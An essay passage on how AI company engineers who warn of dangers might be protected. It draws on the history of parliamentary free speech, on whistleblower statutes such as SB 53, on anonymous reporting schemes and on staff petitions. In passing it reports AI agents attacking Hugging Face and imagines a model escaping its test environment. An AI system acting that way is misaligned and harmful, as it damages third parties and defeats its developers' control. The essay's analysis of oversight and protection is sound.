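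Some members thought it risky to write their privileges down. One warned that a list would exclude whatever was not on it, according to the Commons journal on British History Online. But on 18 December the House entered a Protestation in its journal, claiming that members could debate any urgent business of the kingdom and that only the House could punish them for what they said there. James sent for the journal and tore out the page. UK Parliament's *The Torn Journal* explains that he could not accept that the Commons had inherited privileges he regarded as a royal gift. Edward Coke, a former judge who had helped lead the protest, spent eight months in the Tower.

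James kept employing his fool, Archibald Armstrong, even after Armstrong joked in Spain about the Armada. A fool could be ruder than Coke about the same subject because he had no vote on taxes and nobody would mistake his jokes for policy.

### Charles I and John Eliot

On 2 March 1629 Charles I ordered the House of Commons to adjourn. Denzil Holles and Benjamin Valentine held the Speaker down in his chair while John Eliot tried to get a vote on resolutions against religious innovations and against taxes that Parliament had not granted. Charles had nine members imprisoned.

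Charles's lawyers avoided charging the members simply with what they had said in debate. They first argued that the House had ceased to be the House once the Speaker announced the adjournment, so everything after that was a riot. By January 1630 they had instead charged the members with conspiring to resist the king's order, slander his ministers and assault the Speaker. Chafee says that in free-speech cases the authorities often claim to be punishing something other than speech. The charge had some basis, since two men had manhandled the Speaker. But the judges also accepted that a member who spoke seditiously lost his protection. Chafee believes they had earlier let Charles block the prisoners' bail because they feared for their own jobs.

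Eliot, Holles and Valentine could go free only if they admitted fault and gave security for their good behaviour. Eliot refused and died in the Tower in 1632. Valentine and another member, William Strode, stayed in prison until 1640. They were still there when Armstrong, by then Charles's fool, lost his job in 1638.

In January 1642 Charles came to the House with several hundred armed men to arrest five members, including Holles and Strode, but they had escaped by boat. When he asked the Speaker, William Lenthall, where they were, Lenthall knelt and said that he could neither see nor speak in that place except as the House directed him. In 1397, by contrast, the Commons had given Haxey's name to the king on request.

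Civil war broke out that year, and Parliament's side beheaded Charles in 1649. After his son returned as king, the Commons came across the judgment against Eliot in a new volume of law reports and worried that lawyers would treat it as good law. In 1667 they declared that an Act of 1512 protected every member. Parliament had passed the Act for Richard Strode, after a local court fined him for proposing laws on tin mining and rival miners then kept him in irons in a dungeon. John Vaughan argued for the Commons that a law has to begin with somebody proposing it, so members needed to be as free in debate as Parliament was in passing Acts. The Lords agreed, and then reversed the convictions more than thirty years after Eliot's death.

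### Article 9

James II lost his throne in the revolution of 1688. In February 1689 the two Houses had a declaration of rights read to William of Orange and his wife Mary before offering them the crown. Parliament enacted the declaration as the Bill of Rights that December. Article 9 says that no court, and nobody else outside Parliament, should have "impeached or questioned" what members say in debate or do in its other proceedings.

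James II had not punished members for their speeches, so the clause was not a response to any recent grievance. Chafee suspects its drafters were thinking of Charles I's visit in 1642.

Members now had an immunity, because neither the king nor his judges could change the rule. The House could still punish its own members, as it had punished Wentworth. *Article 9 of the Bill of Rights* (2023) traces the clause to the old idea that Parliament was a court. Parliament gave other people less freedom, and in the eighteenth century it banned the publication of its debates (UK Parliament, *1771 Wilkes*). Article 9 is still law, though Parliament limits what members may say about live court cases (Carter, *Freedom of Speech in Parliament*, 2025).

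### What had changed since Haxey

The Commons' strength came mainly from the king's need for taxes. Chafee thinks that by the 1620s its members were less like foremen than like bankers, whose advice a business has to hear because it needs their loans. This strength lasted only while the king had no other source of money. Charles I raised taxes on his own and managed without a Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots cost more than he could collect.

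The members also learned to act together. The House had given up Haxey and imprisoned Wentworth, but in 1621 even the government's supporters agreed to do no other business until they had defended their privileges. This solidarity did not protect Coke, because James could still dissolve Parliament and lock up its leaders. But a king who punished one member now had a dispute with all of them, and it would resume when he next needed Parliament to grant him money.

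A written rule was less useful by itself. The Act of 1512 was over a century old when Charles imprisoned Eliot, and lawyers could dismiss it as a private favour to one man. The Protestation was clearer, but the king could tear it up. The Bill of Rights was general, and the king could not repeal it on his own.

The rule also meant that after 1689 the king could not take a member before any judge for a speech in Parliament, and had to leave the matter to the House. Eliot's judges had depended on the king who was prosecuting him.

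### What AI company staff have and lack

An AI company depends on its researchers' work somewhat as a king depended on taxes, but the company can usually replace any one researcher, while a king could not replace his taxpayers. If the company's own models could do most of her work, it would need her even less, and she would be in the position of the Commons during the eleven years when Charles I raised money without Parliament.

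Employees can act together, as hundreds at OpenAI did by signing a petition. But they have no body like the House, which had its own officers and records and a recognised power to refuse something the king needed. A company can ignore a petition and keep working.

Written rules do cover dissent at AI companies. The companies' own policies resemble Elizabeth's answer of 1559, under which the queen granted the freedom, set its conditions and judged whether members had met them. A statute is closer to Article 9, because an employer cannot repeal it.

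Engineers most clearly lack an independent forum inside the company. A court would be independent, but an employee normally reaches one after she has lost her job. A panel of fellow engineers would be closer to what the Commons won, and it could decide before a dismissal took effect. Wentworth's case shows the risk of such a panel, because his fellow members feared the queen and locked him up themselves. Engineers whose pay and promotion depended on the same executives might also punish a colleague out of fear.

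A company should not copy Article 9 in full either. The US Constitution gives members of Congress a similar immunity, and Chafee reports that two searches of the records, the second in 1954, found no case in which either House had disciplined a member for something he said about another person. An engineer with that much protection could publish a model's design or slander a colleague and keep her job. Her protection needs exceptions, so it matters a great deal who decides whether one applies.

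### Did it take a war?

A serious objection to drawing any lesson from this history is that the Commons did not persuade anyone. Their case was as good in 1604 as in 1689, and James and Charles both rejected it. The judgment against Haxey was overturned when Richard II was deposed, and Article 9 became law after Parliament had replaced the monarch. Even the war did not settle the question, because the army that beat Charles expelled 140 members from the Commons and later shut the House down. Chafee concludes that people's freedom to speak tends to depend on how much political power they have.

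The objection is right about why the kings gave way, but the winners of the war still had to decide what to write down afterwards, and the earlier arguments influenced that decision. The Protestation of 1621 had already claimed that only the House could punish a member for his speech, and Chafee has little doubt that the debate of 1667 shaped what the drafters of 1689 meant by freedom of speech.

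AI company staff also have an advantage that Wentworth and Eliot lacked. Nobody had authority over the king, so the Commons could bind him only by becoming more powerful than he was. A company is already subject to a legislature, which can forbid it to punish an engineer for dissent, so her colleagues don't first have to defeat their employer.

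## What whistleblower law adds, and where it stops

A law that forbids companies to punish engineers for warnings gives an engineer a legal claim that her employer cannot cancel by rewriting its speak-up policy or putting a gagging clause in her contract. But she normally has to enforce that claim after losing her job, by persuading a court or an agency that her warning helped cause the dismissal. The law makes retaliation more expensive and so less likely.

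The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employers. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes how Congress has protected one sector at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines. Congress has passed no whistleblower law specific to AI, so staff at frontier developers depend mainly on California law.

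### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Its whistleblower chapter protects *covered employees*, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident might be a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A researcher who tests models for hacking skills clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices agents reaching the internet may not. Contractors do not qualify, and an analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists their removal among the changes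 to the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

A covered employee may report two kinds of thing. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

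- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not have covered a warning about the ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, because the danger came from a person with a gun.

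Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the threshold is too high and that employees would have to show more than a good-faith belief. She is right about the threshold, but employees have to prove only that they had reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not that it is real.

The other thing she may report is a breach of the Act's transparency rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Bommasani and colleagues described a company releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, which they could then call dangerous but legal. That release may now be illegal in California, and so may the misleading account of test results in Bullock and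 Arnold's imagined case.

However, the company writes the framework and can change it, much as Anthropic revises its RSP. The Act only requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act also limits whom she may tell. She can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A remark at a launch meeting seems to count if her manager is there. Korbak and Balesni could not rely on SB 53 for their dealings with METR, because it is not on the list. Oddly, the list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which companies must report critical safety incidents.

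Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, but the law requires OpenAI to provide both when covered employees use the channel.

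### Proving why the company did it

A dismissed employee first has to show that her warning was probably a *contributing factor* in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This test matters most when an employer has two motives, as in the case of the engineer who had embarrassed an executive and was the only one of twenty to lose her job for sending out an unapproved document.

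Suppose she is a covered employee, her remark concerned a catastrophic risk, and a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired her anyway. She would lose if she had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not made the remark. Under SB 53 she would probably win, because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That standard has no official percentage, but it requires well over 60 per cent, and the company's case is weaker still because nineteen colleagues received only warnings.

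In a case like this, the company would have to identify the rule and the breach, and give some evidence of how it treats similar breaches, rather than just cite a "breach of trust". But the employee has to sue to force the company to do this, as Devin Kim has sued xAI.

Before the case is over, a judge can also issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The order might put the engineer back in her job. The judge must consider whether keeping her out would frighten her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. This partly solves the problem of an employer that would rather pay damages than keep a critic, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to stop an imminent launch.

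The Act lets a court award a whistleblower her lawyers' fees if she wins. Luskin objects that it does not specify back pay or damages, and that it allows employers to require private arbitration. A worker at a frontier developer may therefore have a strong legal claim and still spend a year arguing about where to bring it and how much she can recover.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older and more general law, fills some of the gaps. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at work with authority over her or the power to investigate. It uses a similar two-stage burden of proof, and courts can issue temporary orders under it too. SB 53 leaves it in place, so the server engineer who isn't a covered employee is still protected if she reports that her company broke its published framework. Neither law protects her if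 she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

### New York and Europe

Most state whistleblower laws have the same limit, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activity either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The law also covers former employees and independent contractors. A worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but she can skip this step if, for example, she reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence. An AI company's engineer in Manhattan may therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous but legal activity when her colleague in San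 Francisco is not.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied the directive to breaches of that Act. Job applicants, contractors and former staff can qualify for protection.

The directive's burden of proof is easier on the employee than California's. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation and the employer has to justify it. The directive also counts conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically violating them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger is more likely to be unlawful in the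 EU.

### Securities rules and the proposed federal law

US securities law addresses gagging agreements more directly than any AI statute. Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sayidali and colleagues point out that imposing a gagging agreement can be a violation even if the company never enforces it. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

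This is valuable because people obey agreements that no court would enforce. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports because employees don't know they are unenforceable. But the rule helps only someone with a securities violation to report. An engineer who believes her company misled investors about a model's safety might have one, and at a listed company the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might also protect her, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. If the company has told investors the truth about a dangerous model, she has nothing to report to the SEC.

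She also has to be careful about whom she tells first. As AIWI warns, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who has complained only inside the company.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties, would fill many of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The bill separately covers security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had warned OpenAI's board about such lapses.

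A dismissed employee would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want three changes. They would make gagging agreements illegal to impose, not just unenforceable. They would protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something awkward. And they would state that taking back someone's equity is retaliation, because a court might regard the value of a private company's shares as too speculative to compensate. Koch runs AIWI, so he is an advocate for whistleblowers, but the point about equity seems clearly right. Daniel Kokotajlo had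 nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, and double back pay is poor compensation for losing shares worth several years' salary.

The bill is still a proposal. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action after the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025, although 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office). In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December.

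### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer on a safety team finds that a model due for release can break into and shut down small hospitals' billing systems without human supervision. She expects about $300 million of damage and probably no deaths. The company has followed its published framework, which has no rule about this, and has made no false statements. She tells her manager in March, a government regulator in April and a newspaper in May.

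| Law | Manager | Regulator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No: the damage is too small | No | No |
| Section 1102.5 | No: the company broke no law | No | No |
| New York, if she works there | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No |
| EU directive, if she works there | Only if the danger breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | On the same condition | On the same condition, and usually only if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
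| Proposed federal Act | Yes | Yes | No |

In California she has no statutory protection at any stage. If her estimate were $1.2 billion instead of $300 million, SB 53 would protect her in March and April. Such estimates are so uncertain that two competent engineers might easily differ by a factor of four, and the company's lawyers would find an expert to support the lower figure.

Luskin suggests that dismissed employees could also claim under California common law that their dismissal violated public policy. This may help some AI staff more than SB 53 does. But California courts look for the policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so an engineer whose employer has broken no rule would have trouble with this claim too.

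The newspaper interview could also weaken a claim based on her earlier reports. If the federal bill had passed and the company fired her in June, her reports in March and April would be protected, and they may well have contributed to the decision. The company would reply that it dismisses anyone who gives confidential test results to a reporter. If it could show that it had always done so, it might win even under the demanding standard of proof. She would have been legally safer if she had not gone to the newspaper after reporting to the regulator, even if the regulator never replied.

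Bullock and Arnold think it sensible for the federal bill to protect only reports made to officials or within the company, because companies have trade secrets to guard. The European rule seems a better compromise, because it lets the public hear of a danger after the authorities have had a chance to act.

### What happened to people who reported

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many of these cases predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed and which was supposed to protect such employees.

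In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly examined more than 700 whistleblower decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the initial stage, where the Labor Department investigates, and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to an administrative judge. The Act's burden of proof favoured employees in the same way that SB 53's does now. Moberly argued that officials had interpreted the Act's protections too strictly and had sometimes misapplied the burden of proof.

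A low win rate does not show that the employees who lost had good cases. Some people who are about to lose their jobs for poor work file weak claims, and companies have a reason to settle strong claims before anyone rules on them. Even so, an engineer who read these figures would be unwise to give up her salary expecting to win it back.

The most recent evidence comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which drew its cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Half of the whistleblowers first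 reported inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider.

These people were famous, and all eventually exposed something, so the sample probably exaggerates how often people suffer. The much larger survey of US federal employees found reprisals far less common, though it missed most people who had lost their jobs for good.

None of this research compares similar employees with and without legal protection, so it cannot show how much retaliation the laws prevent. If a company drops a plan to fire someone because its lawyers mention Sarbanes-Oxley, there is no case to count. SB 53 is too new to have a track record, but California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, starting in January 2027.

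There is better evidence that money affects whether people come forward. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers and suggest a larger share of penalties than the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 30 per cent share of that would be $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

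### When the legislature changes its mind

Like the jester's patron, a legislature can take away the protection it grants. It also sets the terms of that protection at the start, as California did when it removed contractors from SB 53.

The most immediate threat to SB 53 is *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block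 unsafe models* (2026).

If the House draft became law in that form, section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every industry. But the section protects reports of legal violations, and if SB 53's transparency rules no longer applied, a company that ignored its own safety framework might not be breaking any law. An engineer could therefore lose much of her protection even if section 1102.5 stayed the same.

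Pre-emption could also leave her better off if Congress replaced California's rules with broader ones. Obernolte himself co-sponsored the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. But Congress might pass the pre-emption and drop the protections.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. A company and an agency could therefore conceivably agree, without any vote, on secrecy terms that displace some of its protections for engineers on a government project.

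Still, repealing a law is much harder than revoking a manager's promise, because it requires a majority of legislators to vote for it in public, and she is likely to have criticised few of them. Courts also generally presume that a new law does not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly says it does, so a repeal in June would probably not remove her protection for a warning she gave in March.

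Legislators are not impartial, though. Companies lobby them, and trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis. Simpson's objection that every protector needs restraining also applies here, but an AI company has to persuade many people to repeal a law, and its competitors may not all want the same thing. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53.

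Weak enforcement is more like an employer's revocation, because officials can quietly let a protection lapse while the law's text stays the same. Federal employees kept their legal rights from January 2017 until March 2022, but the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their whistleblower appeals, had too few members to decide cases, and thousands piled up. Beri and Baker cite estimates of 30 to 50 staff for about 25,000 tips a year at the SEC, which runs one of the more successful programmes.

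The right to sue partly protects employees when officials fail to act. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, but employees can bring their own retaliation claims, according to the National Law Review. The federal bill would likewise let an engineer sue to get her job back if the Labor Department did not act within 180 days, though an agency could still leave her warning unread.

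## Anonymity, outside bodies, numbers and resignation

Whistleblower law mostly helps an engineer after her employer has punished her. She can also try to make herself hard to punish by hiding her name, going to an outside body that will keep it secret, speaking up alongside hundreds of colleagues, or resigning before she says anything.

### Anonymous reports

Anonymity protects an engineer because a manager can't punish someone he can't identify, but how well it hides her depends on how many people could have written her report.

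The engineer who found a flaw bad enough to stop a launch stood to gain 4 by reporting it under her own name and to lose 10. If an anonymous warning is half as likely to change the decision, because nobody can question its author or judge her record, her expected gain falls to 2. Her manager is just as keen to punish someone, but he has to guess which of the people who knew about the flaw reported it, so her expected loss is 10 divided by their number. On these figures, she reports the flaw anonymously only if more than five people knew about it. Her expected loss is 0.2 if fifty people knew and 3.3 if three did.

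A real manager can do better than guess. If she was the only one of the fifty who objected at the launch meeting, he will suspect her at once, and the company may have a record of who opened the test log she quotes. He could also break up the whole team, which would punish her along with two colleagues who said nothing. She could leave out the details that only three people knew, but a board would probably need them to be convinced.

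A reporter also has to trust whoever receives her report. AIWI found that only the European appendix to OpenAI's policy requires a reporter's consent before information about her identity is shared. Staff elsewhere cannot tell whether they have the same protection.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, according to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. It soon saw that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage trust in the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and NASA has done so through the Aviation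 Safety Reporting System since 1976.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude.

1. She sends NASA a report with her name on it. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else may do the same.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If it does, NASA forwards it to the responsible agency with her name still attached.
3. Otherwise, specialist staff analyse the report and remove her name, her airline's name and anything else that could identify them.
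4. NASA uses what remains to warn the industry about hazards, and adds some reports to a public database.
5. The FAA may not use her report to discipline her. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it will usually waive the penalty.

The waiver applies only if she did not break the rule deliberately, the incident did not involve a crime or an accident or cast doubt on her competence, and the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years. She must also have filed her report within ten days, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's guide, stresses that the finding of a violation stays on her record even when the FAA waives the penalty.

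A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* calls the waiver part of an "immunity concept", but it isn't an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because the FAA grants it in an advisory circular that it has rewritten several times and could rewrite again. The FAA has kept the promise for about fifty years, probably because pilots would soon hear if it broke it, and it would lose thousands of reports a month. The ban on using the reports themselves is in a federal regulation, which is harder to change.

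The system has had trouble keeping up with the number of reports it receives. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997. Experts looked at every report within three days, but they contacted the reporter and wrote a summary for the public database in only 20 per cent of cases. The reports also cannot be used to measure how common a mistake is, since people choose whether to send them and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to do so.

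### What an AI version would need

An AI reporting system could copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports of AI Act breaches in 2025, but the office also helps enforce the Act. An American version would need analysts who can interpret test logs, enough security to stop trade secrets and dangerous methods from leaking, and a law allowing engineers to send it confidential material.

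The waiver would be much harder to copy. A pilot fears the regulator, which can promise not to penalise him. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and fears her employer instead, so the law would have to forbid the company from punishing her or trying to find out who made the report.

Removing names also works better for airlines than for AI companies. Thousands of crews could have written a report about an airliner at the wrong altitude near a big airport. A report that an unreleased model escaped its test environment by an unusual method may describe an event that only four people at one company know about. The body could wait to publish until it has similar reports from several companies, but that would not help if the launch is next week. It could also inspect companies on a regular schedule, so that a visit would not reveal that anyone had complained.

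An engineer who reports that an executive skipped a test is accusing someone, unlike a pilot who reports her own lapse. A reporting system for AI companies would therefore probably receive more reports of failed monitors and misread alerts than of bad decisions by senior people. Those reports would still be useful, as OpenAI's misread alert in June 2026 showed.

### Ombudsmen and advice services

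An organisation's ombudsman is someone staff can talk to in confidence, outside the management chain. He usually has no power to investigate or decide. He can tell an engineer which channel suits her problem, or take it to a senior executive without saying who raised it. A company that employs him can dismiss him or abolish his post. His promise of confidence also has legal limits. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for what employees tell a company's ombudsman, so a judge may order him to reveal what they said. A group of AI companies could employ an ombudsman jointly, which would make it harder for any one of them to remove him.

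Some services already operate independently of the companies. AIWI's Contact Hub puts AI staff in touch with specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free, and its grants help whistleblowers with their costs. These services reduce what an engineer loses if her employer retaliates, but they cannot prevent the retaliation.

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, through which an insider can anonymously question independent experts whom she and AIWI choose together. She is supposed to ask without revealing confidential information. This could help an engineer who doubts she has enough proof. It works best for general questions, such as whether a type of test is adequate. An expert can say much less about a strange result that the engineer can't describe.

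### The pacing petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

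A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The number from OpenAI had reached 394 by the time Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter in October. That is slightly under 4 per cent of its staff, based on a LinkedIn headcount quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

The petition is weak evidence on whether numbers protect people who disagree with their employer. OpenAI could hardly have dismissed 394 people for signing without crippling itself, but it also had no reason to want to. Its chief scientist signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta, which had 62 signatories on the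 first day, is a better test. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked this way of thinking about AI that same day, while his chief scientist signed, as Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reported.

Almost a quarter of all signatories were anonymous, even though the biggest employers agreed with them. Some may have feared managers or future employers, and others may just have disliked publicity. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said he had signed with his real name but the organisers used his pseudonym because they thought it was cooler.

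To get so many signatures, the organisers had to choose mild wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models hacking companies today or machines replacing humanity. The blogger thezvi agreed that the statement was ambiguous but thought it had to be, because fewer people would have signed a blunter one. A statement signed by a thousand people is better suited to a general worry than to a secret test result, which most of them have never seen and so can't vouch for.

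### What labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. If a company fires them for it, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to take them back and pay their lost wages. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the Act to seven non-union machinists at Washington Aluminum who had walked out of a freezing workshop.

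But the dispute must concern the employees' own working conditions. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. In 2004 the Board refused to protect two nurses who reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline, because they had acted out of concern for the patients.

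Engineers who petition about a danger to the public are in much the same position as the nurses. They would have a stronger claim if they jointly demanded a ban on retaliation, since that concerns their own jobs. The Act also excludes supervisors, who may include researchers leading a team. California's Labor Code may help them more, because it forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activity by threatening to fire them, and a petition to the government looks political.

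### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. *Exit* means leaving, as when a customer switches brands, and *voice* means complaining in the hope of improving things. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries.

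He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose failures affect everyone. An engineer who resigns from an AI company still has to live with whatever it releases, so her choice is between criticising it from inside and from outside.

Alex Turner told the New York City Council that he had tried to stop a Google deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He later left the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly to "speak more freely" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

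### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

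Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI. A reader could suspect a publicity stunt, since AI companies sometimes stress the dangers of their products in ways that make them sound powerful. But giving up that much money is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

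He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His warning was a judgement about where the race was heading, which he could make without revealing secrets. He came closest to giving inside evidence at the New York hearing on 5 October, when he testified that AI now wrote most of the companies' code and that staff no longer checked it very carefully.

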